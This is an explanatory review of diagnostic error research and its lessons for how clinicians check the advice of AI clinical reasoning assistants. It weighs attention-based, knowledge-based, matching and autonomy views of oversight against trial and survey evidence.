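# Lessons from diagnostic error research for overseeing AI clinical reasoning assistants

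## Diagnostic error and the task of checking AI advice

A diagnostic error is a missed, wrong or delayed diagnosis. According to *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors*, the US National Academy of Medicine and the World Health Organization define it somewhat more widely, as a failure either to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem or to communicate that explanation to the patient. Under this definition, failing to tell the patient a correct diagnosis is also an error.

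Patient-safety researchers were late to study diagnostic error. Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023) recall in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* that *To Err Is Human*, the 1999 report that put medical error on the US policy agenda, mentioned diagnosis only in passing. Researchers have since tested a range of methods for catching people's wrong diagnoses. Clinicians now also have to catch wrong diagnoses suggested by clinical AI assistants. These are systems, usually built on a large language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), that propose diagnoses, tests or treatment for a described patient. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) observe in *First, do NOHARM* that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it. Whether the older methods can help with that review depends on how diagnosis goes wrong and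 how the clinician and the AI divide the work.

### The scale of the problem

Estimates of diagnostic error depend heavily on where researchers look and what they count. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* gives a common figure for US outpatient care of 5% of adults, or about 12 million people a year. Hospital figures are higher. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* found errors in 52 of 347 patients (15%). Forty-three of those patients came to some harm and five to major harm.

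*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 795,000 Americans a year die or become permanently disabled because someone misdiagnosed a dangerous disease. This was the first national estimate of serious harm across all care settings. No registry counts such cases, so the researchers started with the yearly number of new cases of 15 vascular events, infections and cancers, which they took from hospital discharge data and cancer registries. For each disease, they multiplied this number by the share of cases that clinicians miss or diagnose late, according to clinical studies, and by the share of those errors that end in death or permanent disability. For stroke, 952,000 cases a year and an error rate of 17.5% give about 166,000 errors, of which some 94,000 lead to serious harm.

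Adding the less common diseases in the three groups, at average error rates, brought the team's total to 603,000 serious harms. Earlier clinical studies had suggested that these groups account for 75.8% of all serious harm from misdiagnosis, which implies about 795,000 serious harms overall (603,000 / 0.758), including 371,000 deaths and 424,000 disabilities. The plausible range is 598,000 to 1,023,000. The estimate covers only missed and late diagnoses, not harm from unnecessary tests or overdiagnosis.

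In an accompanying editorial, Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues questioned the estimate's assumptions about how often errors lead to serious harm. Every calculation uses one average rate, 30.8%, which comes from 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors in five studies. Two of the studies were surveys that asked physicians to recall an error, and people tend to recall the bad ones. In two others, researchers reviewed records they had selected for warning signs of harm. Both designs probably push the rate up. The fifth study relied on voluntary incident reports, which probably pushed it down. None of the studies had a control group to show what would have happened to the same patients with a prompt diagnosis, so the editorialists prefer to say that errors contributed to the harm. They also doubted that missing a secondary diagnosis does as much damage as missing the main one. Newman-Toker and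 colleagues had also calculated an estimate using only main diagnoses, which was 549,000, and the editorialists think this is closer to the truth.

A related review for the federal government estimated that misdiagnosis in US emergency departments causes 250,000 deaths a year, and it drew a much angrier response. In ACEP Now's *An Incorrect Report on Emergency Department Diagnostic Errors* (2023), emergency physicians complained that the error rate came from three small studies with a total of 1,758 patients. Hardeep Singh, who studies diagnostic error and considers it a serious problem, told the magazine in *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* that "when numbers are estimated with flawed data, you lose trust".

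It is defensible to conclude from this evidence that misdiagnosis seriously harms half a million patients a year, but not that better diagnosis would save them all. Newman-Toker and colleagues call the preventable share uncertain. Someone with a dangerous disease has about an 11% chance that clinicians will miss it at first, but someone who visits a doctor for any reason has less than a 0.1% chance of serious harm from a misdiagnosis. Errors are numerous because there are so many visits, though any one clinician seldom sees a disastrous error.

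### How a diagnosis forms, and how it fails

Suppose a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a cough, breathlessness and a sharp pain when she breathes in. The physician draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain these findings, weighted by how likely and how dangerous each one is. The list includes pneumonia, heart failure and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung). Her temperature is slightly raised and the chest X-ray shows a faint shadow at the base of one lung, so the physician ranks pneumonia first and sends her home with antibiotics. Two days later she returns, no better and with a fast pulse. When asked about her legs, she says one calf has been swollen since a long flight. Embolism now explains more of her findings than pneumonia does, including the shadow, because lung tissue beyond a clot can die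 and show up on an X-ray. The physician orders a scan of the lung arteries.

The revision worked in this case, but it often fails. Newman-Toker and colleagues put the error rate for venous clots, which include pulmonary embolism, at about one case in five. *The Role of Clinical Reasoning in Diagnostic Excellence*, a primer from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), describes two kinds of thinking in diagnosis. Clinicians can think quickly and intuitively, matching the patient to remembered cases, or slowly and deliberately, weighing the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis. They rely on fast thinking for most everyday diagnosis, usually with good results, but both kinds can go wrong.

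Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first diagnosis or suggestion encountered. When antibiotics fail, a physician who has anchored on pneumonia blames a resistant germ and changes the drug. Premature closure means treating a working diagnosis as final and ending the search, so the physician never asks about the legs. The two overlap so much that the primer lists them as a single entry in its table of biases. They also spread between clinicians, since a colleague who takes over a patient labelled "pneumonia" tends to keep treating pneumonia. Researchers disagree over whether biases like these or gaps in knowledge cause most diagnostic errors.

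The physician in this case could consult an AI assistant at several points. If the physician asks which antibiotic to try next for a pneumonia that has not responded, the question is already based on the wrong diagnosis. When the physician enters only the findings at the first visit, the assistant can introduce the anchor itself by listing pneumonia first.

### What the assistants do and who uses them

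The user types a question or describes a patient, and the assistant returns a written answer, such as a differential diagnosis, a suggested work-up, or a choice of drug and dose. Many products made for clinicians first retrieve passages from the medical literature and then write the answer from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The exchange can become a conversation. One physician told The New York Times that he first asked OpenEvidence, a popular product of this kind, factual questions and now regards it as "a consultant, a thought partner".

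Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* summarises an October 2026 JAMA paper on about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence. Monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and clinicians sent about 270 million queries in that period. Just over half of the queries concerned clinical decisions, mostly treatment and management. About 37 million (13.9%) concerned diagnosis.

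Nonalgorithmic's blog post *When the answer will be there* (2026) gives further detail from the paper. Questions about fields other than the clinician's own made up 88% of the total in emergency medicine and 35% in the specialty with the lowest share. Among doctors, those within ten years of graduation were the heaviest users relative to their numbers. Both findings matter for oversight because they mean that many of the people checking the answers lack either specialist knowledge of the topic or long experience. Three of the paper's authors work for OpenEvidence. The paper has no data on whether the answers were right or whether patients did better.

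Surveys suggest that diagnostic use is more modest. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which ran in January and February, the headline figure is that over 80% of physicians use AI professionally, but that combines the 72% who had at least one use for AI in their practice with another 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, up from 13% in 2024. Only 17% reported using AI to assist diagnosis, up from 12%. These two categories probably overlap, since a physician who looks up the causes of a persistent cough could report either use.

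### Three ways to divide the work

"Human oversight" covers several different jobs. The most familiar is overseeing advice given on request, where the clinician decides when to consult the assistant, what to tell it and what to do with the reply. OpenEvidence works this way, as did the chatbot in a randomised study by Wu and colleagues, which 101 generalist physicians could consult while writing management plans. In cases where physicians used the AI, they averaged only 1.8 exchanges. The assistant's information about the patient is only as good as the clinician's description, and a clinician who feels sure may never ask for advice.

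In the second arrangement, the clinician reaches a decision and the AI then comments on it. This protects the clinician's first judgement from the AI's influence, but the clinician's judgement can still influence the AI. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which the AI repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second. When it answered first, its list contained all of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases. These figures come from an after-the-fact analysis of 58 cases, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but an AI that repeats the clinician's diagnoses is a poor check on them. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. If the AI also works from the patient's data alone, neither judgement can influence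 the other.

Under the third arrangement, the AI makes proposals and the clinician approves each one or audits a sample afterwards. *Counsel Health Launches Counsel Studio* (Pennic, 2026) describes a commercial version, a platform that lets health plans and consumer apps offer AI primary care supervised by physicians. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (The Star, 2026) reports that a Utah programme begun in 2026 automates prescription refills, previously a task for doctors, and that physicians elsewhere in the country are wary of it. Some in the industry want to go much further. *AI is coming for primary care* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) quotes a wearables executive on the potential for "completely autonomous self-driving doctors".

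Sign-off changes the clinician's job more than the other arrangements do. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift from decision-maker to reviewer, with the clinician as the "final filter", and warns that people do not always review consistently. A physician who signs off on "pneumonia, start antibiotics" may never have drawn up a differential diagnosis.

### What can go wrong in the check

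Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny. AHRQ notes that time pressure and heavy workloads make it worse, and hospitals often buy AI tools to relieve those same conditions. Automation complacency is a related tendency to monitor a system poorly, especially one that is nearly always right. Users of a more accurate assistant may therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes, even though it makes fewer.

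The mistakes take two forms. An error of commission is recommending or doing something inappropriate, such as giving the woman with the clot a second antibiotic. An error of omission is leaving out something necessary, such as the scan of her lung arteries. Omissions are harder for a reviewer to spot, because every line of the advice can be correct and the reviewer has to work out unaided what is missing. Omissions also made up more than 80% of the severe errors when Wu and colleagues tested 24 AI systems on real requests for specialist advice.

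Diagnostic error research offers four kinds of remedy. Debiasing is training or prompting intended to reduce systematic errors of judgement, for example by making clinicians name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. A diagnostic time-out is a planned pause to reconsider the working diagnosis, often with a checklist. A second opinion brings in another clinician, or now an AI system, in the hope that the second reviewer will not make the same mistake. Calibration feedback shows clinicians how often they are right when they feel sure. Few clinicians learn this in ordinary practice because most healthcare organisations have no systematic way of detecting diagnostic errors. According to the UCSF primer, workplace tools of this sort, including time-outs and second opinions, may modestly improve accuracy.

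### Why most of the evidence comes from written cases

Most tests of these remedies, with or without AI, use vignettes, which are written patient cases for which the researchers already know the right answer. Vignettes are practical because a hundred physicians can work through the same one, researchers can assign them at random to different conditions, and a wrong answer hurts nobody. Trials in real clinics have to be very large. Newman-Toker and colleagues estimate that misdiagnosis causes serious harm in about 0.08% of visits. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need nearly 60,000 visits in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a method that halved this rate, and someone would have to establish the true diagnosis for every visit. Researchers can instead count errors, which are more frequent than harms, but people disagree over what counts as an error.

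Vignettes are convenient, but they leave out parts of diagnosis. The writer has already gathered the information and picked out what matters. A vignette about the woman with the clot would mention her swollen calf, whereas the physician at the bedside had to think to ask about it. Vignette studies therefore miss failures to take a full history or notice a physical sign. If physicians read each case once and answer once, the studies also miss the slow revision of a diagnosis over days. Vignettes also lack the interruptions and fatigue of a real shift, and the physicians know they are being tested.

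Some newer studies use material closer to real practice. Wu and colleagues used electronic consultations, in which a physician writes to a specialist who answers from the patient's record alone, and kept the gaps and distractions that editors normally remove from teaching cases. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) started from 620 questions that physicians in 30 specialties had sent to OpenEvidence. Both studies avoid the artificial wording of test cases, but they still rely on experts to judge the answers and do not follow what happened to the patients.

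Vigilance is the hardest thing to reproduce in an experiment. To test whether physicians catch bad AI advice, an experimenter has to supply a fair amount of it, so a participant may meet several errors in an hour. A physician who uses a good assistant on the wards may go weeks without meeting a serious one, and automation complacency sets in under those conditions. Vignette studies therefore probably make clinicians look more watchful than they are at work.

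## Four views on how clinicians should check AI

Suppose an AI assistant ranks pneumonia first for the woman with the clot in her lung, and the physician agrees and sends her home. Researchers and physicians disagree about how to prevent that mistake, and most of their arguments fall under one of four views. According to the attention view, the physician knew enough to doubt the answer but never stopped to examine it. The knowledge view is that stopping would have helped little, because the physician was missing a fact about the disease or the patient's leg. Supporters of the matching view would first ask how accurate the physician and the assistant each are on cases like hers, and whether they tend to fail on the same ones. The autonomy view is that once AI alone diagnoses better than physicians, having physicians check it makes care worse.

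These labels describe arguments better than people, because some researchers have supported more than one view. Sílvia Mamede, who studies medical education in Rotterdam, has co-written papers supporting both the attention view and the knowledge view. Laura Zwaan and Adam Rodman argued for parts of the knowledge view and for the matching view within the same year.

### The attention view

This view grew out of dual-process theory, the psychological account of fast and slow thinking. Croskerry (2009), in *A Universal Model of Diagnostic Reasoning*, turned the theory into a step-by-step model of diagnosis. Physicians diagnose by intuition (System 1) when they recognise the pattern of a patient's symptoms, and by analysis (System 2) when the pattern is unfamiliar or ambiguous. Practice makes slow diagnoses fast. For example, a student doesn't recognise a shingles rash the first time, but after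 seeing enough of them diagnoses it automatically.

Intuition and analysis can each override the other. A rash may look like shingles at first glance, but shingles normally stays within the strip of skin that one nerve supplies, on one side of the body. If the rash crosses the midline, the physician should reject the first impression on analysis, a step Croskerry calls a "rational override". Intuition overrides analysis when a physician knows a well-tested rule for estimating the chance of pulmonary embolism but ignores it because of a feeling about the patient. Croskerry accepts that this is occasionally wise, but considers it irrational as a general strategy.

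Analysis takes effort, so it fails when people are tired or distracted. Croskerry cites evidence that fatigue and lack of sleep can increase diagnostic errors fivefold. Intuition does badly when patients have unusual symptoms. In one large study of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and closely related conditions), the error rate was ten times higher among patients without chest pain.

*Cognitive debiasing 1* (Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede, 2013) describes a man of 55 who came to a busy walk-in clinic just before it closed. He had been constipated for four days, his lower back hurt and his legs tingled. The physician prescribed a stronger laxative. That night the man could not urinate, and an emergency physician diagnosed cauda equina syndrome, a compression of the nerves at the base of the spine that can cause permanent loss of bladder control. He recovered after immediate surgery. Back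 pain and tingling legs are textbook clues to a nerve problem, and the patient had volunteered both. On the attention view, he needed a physician who would stop and ask which symptoms constipation did not explain. Croskerry and colleagues admit that nobody can tell from such a description which kind of thinking the physician was using, and that evidence for the role of bias in medical diagnosis was still scarce.

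Croskerry's 2009 paper compares a physician's use of a decision support tool with stepping back to examine one's own thinking. The comparison works if the physician already has a diagnosis in mind and the tool gives a reason to reconsider it. But an assistant that answers first provides a fluent, plausible diagnosis without effort from the physician, much as intuition does. The physician then has to use analysis to reject a suggestion that came from outside their own thinking.

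AHRQ lists four ways this can fail. Two are automation complacency and automation bias. The third is functional fixedness, or difficulty thinking past the most obvious solution. Once a plausible diagnosis is on the screen, less common ones come to mind less readily. The fourth is confirmation bias, the habit of favouring information that fits what one already believes. A physician who suspects pneumonia and sees the assistant list it may feel that this is independent confirmation. But if the physician's description left out everything that pointed to other diagnoses, the assistant's answer adds very little.

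The argument for debiasing therefore has three premises:

1. Clinicians usually know enough to recognise a wrong answer.
2. They accept it because they do not examine it.
3. A deliberate step at the right moment will make them examine it.

If all three hold, hospitals should train clinicians to notice their biases and should build cognitive forcing into the software, meaning rules or designs that make a person take a deliberate step before deciding. For example, a program could hide the assistant's diagnosis until physicians have entered their own.

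The first premise needs the most support, and its defenders cite malpractice records. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein, 2018) cites an analysis of more than 23,000 Massachusetts claims, a fifth of which involved a diagnostic error. Reviewers found a lapse in clinical reasoning in 73% of the diagnostic cases, but attributed only 3% of all claims to a knowledge deficit. The contrast is smaller than it looks because the percentages have different bases. If all the knowledge-deficit claims involved diagnosis, they would make up 15% of the diagnostic cases, still far below the 73% that involved a reasoning lapse.

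It is harder to define a lapse in reasoning. Royce and colleagues include failures to update a patient's history, order the right test or refer to a specialist. They add that even in the knowledge-deficit cases, the doctor knew of the disease but did not consider it. A reader of a claims file cannot tell whether a physician who never thought of cauda equina syndrome was hasty or had learned about it in a lecture years earlier and never connected it with constipation.

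### The knowledge view

Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, accept that diagnosis involves both fast and slow thinking but deny that fast thinking causes the errors and slow thinking corrects them. They argue that intuition draws mostly on remembered patients and analysis on formal knowledge, and that either fails when the relevant knowledge is missing or does not come to mind. Norman made much the same case in 2017 with a group that included Mamede, and Royce and colleagues were partly replying to it.

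The two accounts make different predictions. If biases cause most errors, hurrying should cause more errors, experience should do little to prevent them, and learning to recognise a bias should help. If missing knowledge causes most errors, experience should reduce them, moderate time pressure should make little difference, and only information relevant to the case should help. Experience seems to help during training, since senior residents usually make fewer errors than junior ones. The pattern is less clear later in a career. Most studies find that diagnostic accuracy declines slightly with age, which doesn't fit either account particularly well.

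Supporters of the knowledge view also distrust the evidence for bias, most of which comes from reviews of cases that went wrong. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* describes one such review of 100 diagnostic errors in academic hospitals, in which the investigators attributed only about 3% to knowledge deficits. But investigators in such reviews already know the outcome. Zwaan and several colleagues gave experts on diagnostic error case work-ups in which two diagnoses were equally likely. The experts hardly agreed on which biases were present. They found about twice as many biases when they learned that the physician had picked the wrong diagnosis as when the physician had picked the right one, although the reasoning was identical. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants to teach clinicians to spot their own biases, because experts with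 the whole case on paper could not identify biases consistently.

Rodman and Zwaan applied the argument to AI in a 2026 editorial in BMJ Quality & Safety. They think that experts owe much of their skill to mental shortcuts and that many apparent biases are really gaps in knowledge. Vignettes written to induce a particular error show that it can happen, but not how often it does, and they make the same criticism of studies that look for human-like biases in language models. A model's biases come from statistical associations, whereas emotion and circumstances can contribute to a clinician's. Finding a named fallacy in a model's answer reveals little about whether the model helps anyone care for patients. Physicians already ask colleagues for second opinions knowing that colleagues can be wrong. Rodman and Zwaan think AI should be judged by whether a clinician does better with a fallible assistant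 than without one.

On this view, telling clinicians to be sceptical of AI is weak advice. Suppose an assistant is right in 90 cases out of 100, and a physician who cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones rejects 20 of the 100. On average, 18 of the rejected answers will be right and two wrong. Scepticism helps only if the physician mainly doubts the wrong answers, and that takes knowledge of the subject. A large share of OpenEvidence queries are about specialties other than the clinician's own, which suggests that clinicians often consult an assistant because they lack this knowledge.

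Better checks would then supply whatever is missing. Sometimes that is medical knowledge, which could come from a specialist, a list of diagnoses to consider for a given symptom, or a reference that the clinician can read. The American Medical Association (AMA) has moved in this direction. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies calling for standards on how AI tools attribute their evidence and explain their answers, so that physicians can evaluate them. In other cases the missing fact is about the patient. Reflecting longer on a typed summary will not reveal a swollen calf that nobody asked about, but a physician who knows that lung clots often start in the legs has a reason to go back and check for one.

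The truth probably lies between these two views. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, concludes that biases and knowledge deficits contribute to diagnostic failure to a comparable degree. It predicts that AI support will help most when it improves access to relevant knowledge without adding to the clinician's mental load, but it found no study that tested this directly. The two causes also overlap, because a physician's failure to recall something they know can be described as either a lapse of attention or a failure of access. The difference matters most in writing prompts for physicians. A general prompt such as "Could you be wrong?" is enough if the physician already knows the answer, while a specific one such as "Has anyone looked at her legs?" works even if the physician would never have thought to check.

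### The matching view

Both views assume that the clinician should correct the AI. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu question this in a 2026 NEJM AI article responding to a trial that exposed physicians to wrong advice from ChatGPT. In their framework, the right kind of check depends on whether the clinician or the AI is more accurate at the task, and on whether they err on different cases.

Accuracy figures alone do not show how many of an AI's errors a clinician's own diagnosis could help correct. Suppose that over 100 cases the AI is wrong in ten and the clinician, working alone, is wrong in 20. A case that both get wrong when each works alone is a shared error, and the clinician's own diagnosis is no help in correcting it. The AI's ten errors might all be shared, or the clinician might have the right answer to all ten. If the errors were statistically independent, about two of the ten would be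 shared. The accuracy figures are the same in all three situations, so researchers have to measure the overlap separately.

The framework's four zones are human-dominant, AI-dominant, hybrid review and disagreement resolution. In the human-dominant zone, the clinician is clearly the better judge and the AI's answer is at most a suggestion. One example is deciding whether a breathless patient is about to collapse. A physician at the bedside can see how hard she is working to breathe and whether she can finish a sentence, while the assistant has only what someone typed. A wrong answer from the assistant should do little harm here if the clinician forms a judgement first.

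The AI-dominant zone reverses this, and a clinician should have a good reason before replacing the AI's answer with their own (an override). Adjusting insulin doses may belong here. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their doses. They reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, against more than 56 days for patients whose physicians made the adjustments. The task suits a machine because it has a clear target and frequent measurements. A clinician who reconsidered every adjustment would bring back much of the delay, and would do better to watch for events outside the program's data, such as a patient no longer eating.

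Hybrid review, in which the clinician and the assistant both assess every patient, is for tasks where they are about equally good but make mistakes on different cases. Rodman and Zwaan's editorial suggests that an assistant's differential diagnosis may reflect how common each disease is in the general population, and that the clinician can adjust it for local conditions. If a child has a fever and a rash, for example, the assistant is less likely to miss a rare disease, but the clinician may know that there are three cases of measles at the child's school. A mismatch between their lists is a reason to look again.

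Sometimes the clinician and the AI still disagree after a second look. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, give an example that fits the disagreement resolution zone. An endocrinologist examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor defers to the AI, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy, and the patient comes to harm if the AI was right. The extra work and the risk of blame both push the doctor towards agreeing with the AI, whatever the scan shows. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that the "clinician in the loop" shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe. A hospital could reduce the pressure by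 sending such scans to another specialist who has not seen either opinion.

The matching view is the most sensible of the four in principle, but the hardest to apply. A hospital would need to know how well its own clinicians and its current AI model perform on each type of task, and a new version of the model could make last year's measurements useless. Choosing the zone for a patient can also require the diagnosis that the check is supposed to protect. The woman with the clot, for example, looks like a routine case of chest infection, which an assistant might handle very well, until someone asks about her leg.

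### The autonomy view

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (August 2026) argue in the JAMA opinion article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, adding a human to correct its errors tends to lower performance. They support this claim, the article's most contentious, with a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on human-AI teams and a later review of clinical studies. They also argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at five tasks: gathering information from the patient, drawing up a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment in line with guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen because AI is improving quickly while physicians who rely on it lose skill.

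This contradicts what many people in medical computing have long believed. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) calls it the fundamental theorem of informatics: a person and a computer together will outperform either one alone. Simple arithmetic shows how the theorem can fail. Let e be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the clinician corrects, and w the share of the AI's right answers that the clinician replaces with wrong ones. The check improves accuracy only if

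e × c > (1 − e) × w.

If an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, a clinician who corrects half of its errors and changes 3% of its right answers to wrong ones will correct 50 cases and make 27 wrong, a net gain of 23. If a better model is wrong in only 20 cases, the same clinician will correct ten and make about 29 wrong, a net loss of about 19. The clinician's skill hasn't changed, but there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake.

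According to Medical Economics, Emanuel and colleagues point to algorithm aversion and deskilling to explain why physicians would spoil right answers. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to distrust and reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. It appears in about three quarters of the studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. Researchers have already documented deskilling among endoscopists who used AI during colonoscopies. The attention view rests on the opposite worry, that clinicians accept too much AI advice. Both problems can exist, because a physician may distrust AI in familiar cases and defer to it in unfamiliar ones. But a warning that makes clinicians reject more advice of every kind would also make them reject more good advice.

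Emanuel and colleagues cite comparisons in which AI far outperformed physicians, though some of the comparisons favored the AI. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists scored 15.9% on a subset of 302. A Microsoft system solved about four times as many of 56 difficult cases as physicians did, but the physicians worked without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulations, and they mention studies in which physicians equalled or beat AI, including at diagnosing an intermittent heart rhythm disorder and cases with atypical features.

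Their analogy with chess is weaker. By 2017, chess programs playing alone had overtaken the best teams of humans and programs. But a chess program has complete information about the position, and the result of the game is soon known. In medicine, part of the skill is gathering information about the patient.

Two further objections concern the inequality. First, it counts all errors equally, but missing a clot in the lung is far worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test. A check that lowered average accuracy could still save lives if clinicians were good at catching the dangerous errors and the mistakes they introduced were mostly harmless. Second, w can change. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* notes that many participants in the studies where AI alone beat humans with AI had never used such systems before. Training might reduce the number of right answers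 that clinicians wrongly change, but it may not do so as fast as the models improve.

Emanuel and colleagues predict that autonomous AI will be ready for some medical workflows, perhaps many, by 2030. Two of the four authors could gain financially if regulators agree. Neal Khosla is the chief executive of Curai Health, an AI primary care company, and his father Vinod Khosla has investments in Curai Health and OpenAI. *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile commentary in The Medical Republic, adds that Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House adviser, is a venture partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings. These interests are a reason to look closely at which studies the argument relies on, though they do not refute it.

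### The professional bodies' replies

The two main professional bodies reject autonomous diagnosis. The American College of Physicians, which represents internists, holds that AI "should be limited to a supportive role in clinical decision-making". The American Medical Association's June policies require physician oversight whenever AI is used in patient care. They describe AI as an assistive tool, and the association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" for that reason.

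The fullest case for this view appears in the AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework published in the same week as the JAMA article. It argues that besides finding the most probable diagnosis, someone has to weigh competing risks, consider what the patient wants and answer for the result, and that this judgement becomes more important as machines take over the processing of information. The woman with the clot might have to choose between a scan that exposes her to radiation and a small chance of missing something fatal, and two well-informed patients could choose differently. The AMA accepts that technology can safely take on some of the tasks physicians now perform, and wants physicians to help decide which.

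In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, replied to the JAMA article more bluntly that carrying out a diagnostic test is not the same as practising medicine. This is a fair point about medicine, but it does not refute the factual claim. If a physician's review makes diagnoses less accurate, it harms patients, and the physician's other strengths do not depend on it. An accountable doctor could explain a diagnosis and help the patient choose a treatment without second-guessing the AI's reasoning. The AMA also has an interest in the matter, since it represents the doctors whose work is at stake.

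Both sides cite deskilling as evidence. Emanuel and colleagues expect it to make physicians' checks worse. The AMA draws the opposite conclusion, that medical schools must preserve independent expertise so that someone can still oversee the machines. Which conclusion is right depends partly on whether physicians can maintain a skill they seldom need.

Ranji gives the better empirical reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, drawing on decades of attempts to improve hospital care. Hospitals often got better at the steps they measured, such as following a guideline, without patients getting any healthier. Most of the comparisons in the JAMA article measure steps of this kind. Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which an AI system improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but made no difference to how often treatment failed. The trial tested clinicians with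 AI, so Emanuel and colleagues could answer that it provides no evidence about AI working alone. But it does show that better scores on intermediate steps may not improve patients' outcomes, and no one has shown that AI working alone avoids this problem.

Removing the clinician's check would also mean that someone else had to check the AI. In a discussion paper published the same week, the US Food and Drug Administration considered assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are evaluated. Checking would then happen mainly before the system was used with patients. Such testing can establish how often a system is wrong but not which patients it is wrong about.

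### Where the views disagree about the facts

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much accuracy a patient should give up for an accountable human decision, but much of it is about facts that researchers can investigate.

The attention and knowledge views differ over whether a clinician who accepts a wrong answer could have rejected it without help. An experimenter could test this by asking clinicians to reconsider, either with no new information or with a relevant fact. Clinicians who correct the AI's errors with no new information already had the knowledge they needed, while those who improve only after receiving the fact lacked it. Both tests must include cases in which the AI is right, because otherwise a prompt that made clinicians reject every answer would look like a success.

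To apply the matching view, a hospital needs an estimate of how many AI errors are shared errors and a way to tell in advance which answers deserve a second look. The clinician's or the AI's confidence could be used as a signal, but only if it is higher when the answer is right. Without a usable signal, the hospital can assign whole categories of work to a zone but cannot identify the exceptional patients within it.

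The case for the autonomy view depends on c, how many of the AI's errors clinicians correct, and w, how many of its correct answers they change to wrong ones. Studies need to measure both in clinicians using current models on realistic cases, and to count the harm each mistake would cause as well as the number of mistakes. A physician who changes 30 correct diagnoses to similar but wrong ones with the same treatment, and catches one missed clot, lowers the accuracy score but leaves the patients better off overall.

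## Training, warnings and reflection as defences against error

If the attention view is right, teaching clinicians about bias, or making them stop and reflect, should reduce their errors. Researchers have been testing this on clinicians' own mistakes for well over a decade. More recently, they have begun planting mistakes in an AI assistant's advice to see whether physicians catch them.

### Teaching clinicians to notice bias

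*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial with 191 final-year medical students at McMaster University in Canada. During a four-week placement in emergency medicine, 145 of them attended a 90-minute seminar on two biases, and the other 46 had that time for private study. The biases were search satisficing (stopping at the first abnormality and missing a second) and availability bias (choosing a diagnosis because it comes to mind easily). The instructors taught students to monitor their own thinking, identify a possible bias and take a deliberate step to counter it.

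More than three weeks later, the students sat a computer-based exam. Some cases had two correct diagnoses, such as an X-ray showing both a broken bone in the hand and a dislocated finger joint. In these cases, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for the second diagnosis. In cases where a rare disease resembled a common one, such as a lung abscess that could pass for pneumonia, 45% of each group gave the correct diagnosis. The researchers also included two cases with only one correct diagnosis each, to check whether the seminar made students search too much. In those, 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others still reported a second diagnosis.

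Students in both groups were at least as likely to report a second diagnosis when there was none as when there was one. These false findings are hard to explain as lapses of attention. Many of the students probably could not read the X-rays and heart tracings well enough to tell the difference, and reminding them to keep looking would not teach them how.

The trial had weaknesses and may have missed a modest benefit. The researchers gave the seminar to the first eight groups of students to come through the placement and used the next three as controls, rather than randomising the students. They had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 20 percentage points, which would be a large effect for one seminar, and a much smaller chance of detecting a difference of five. Sherbino and colleagues also suggest that beginners may already reason slowly and deliberately, in which case this kind of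 training might help experienced doctors more.

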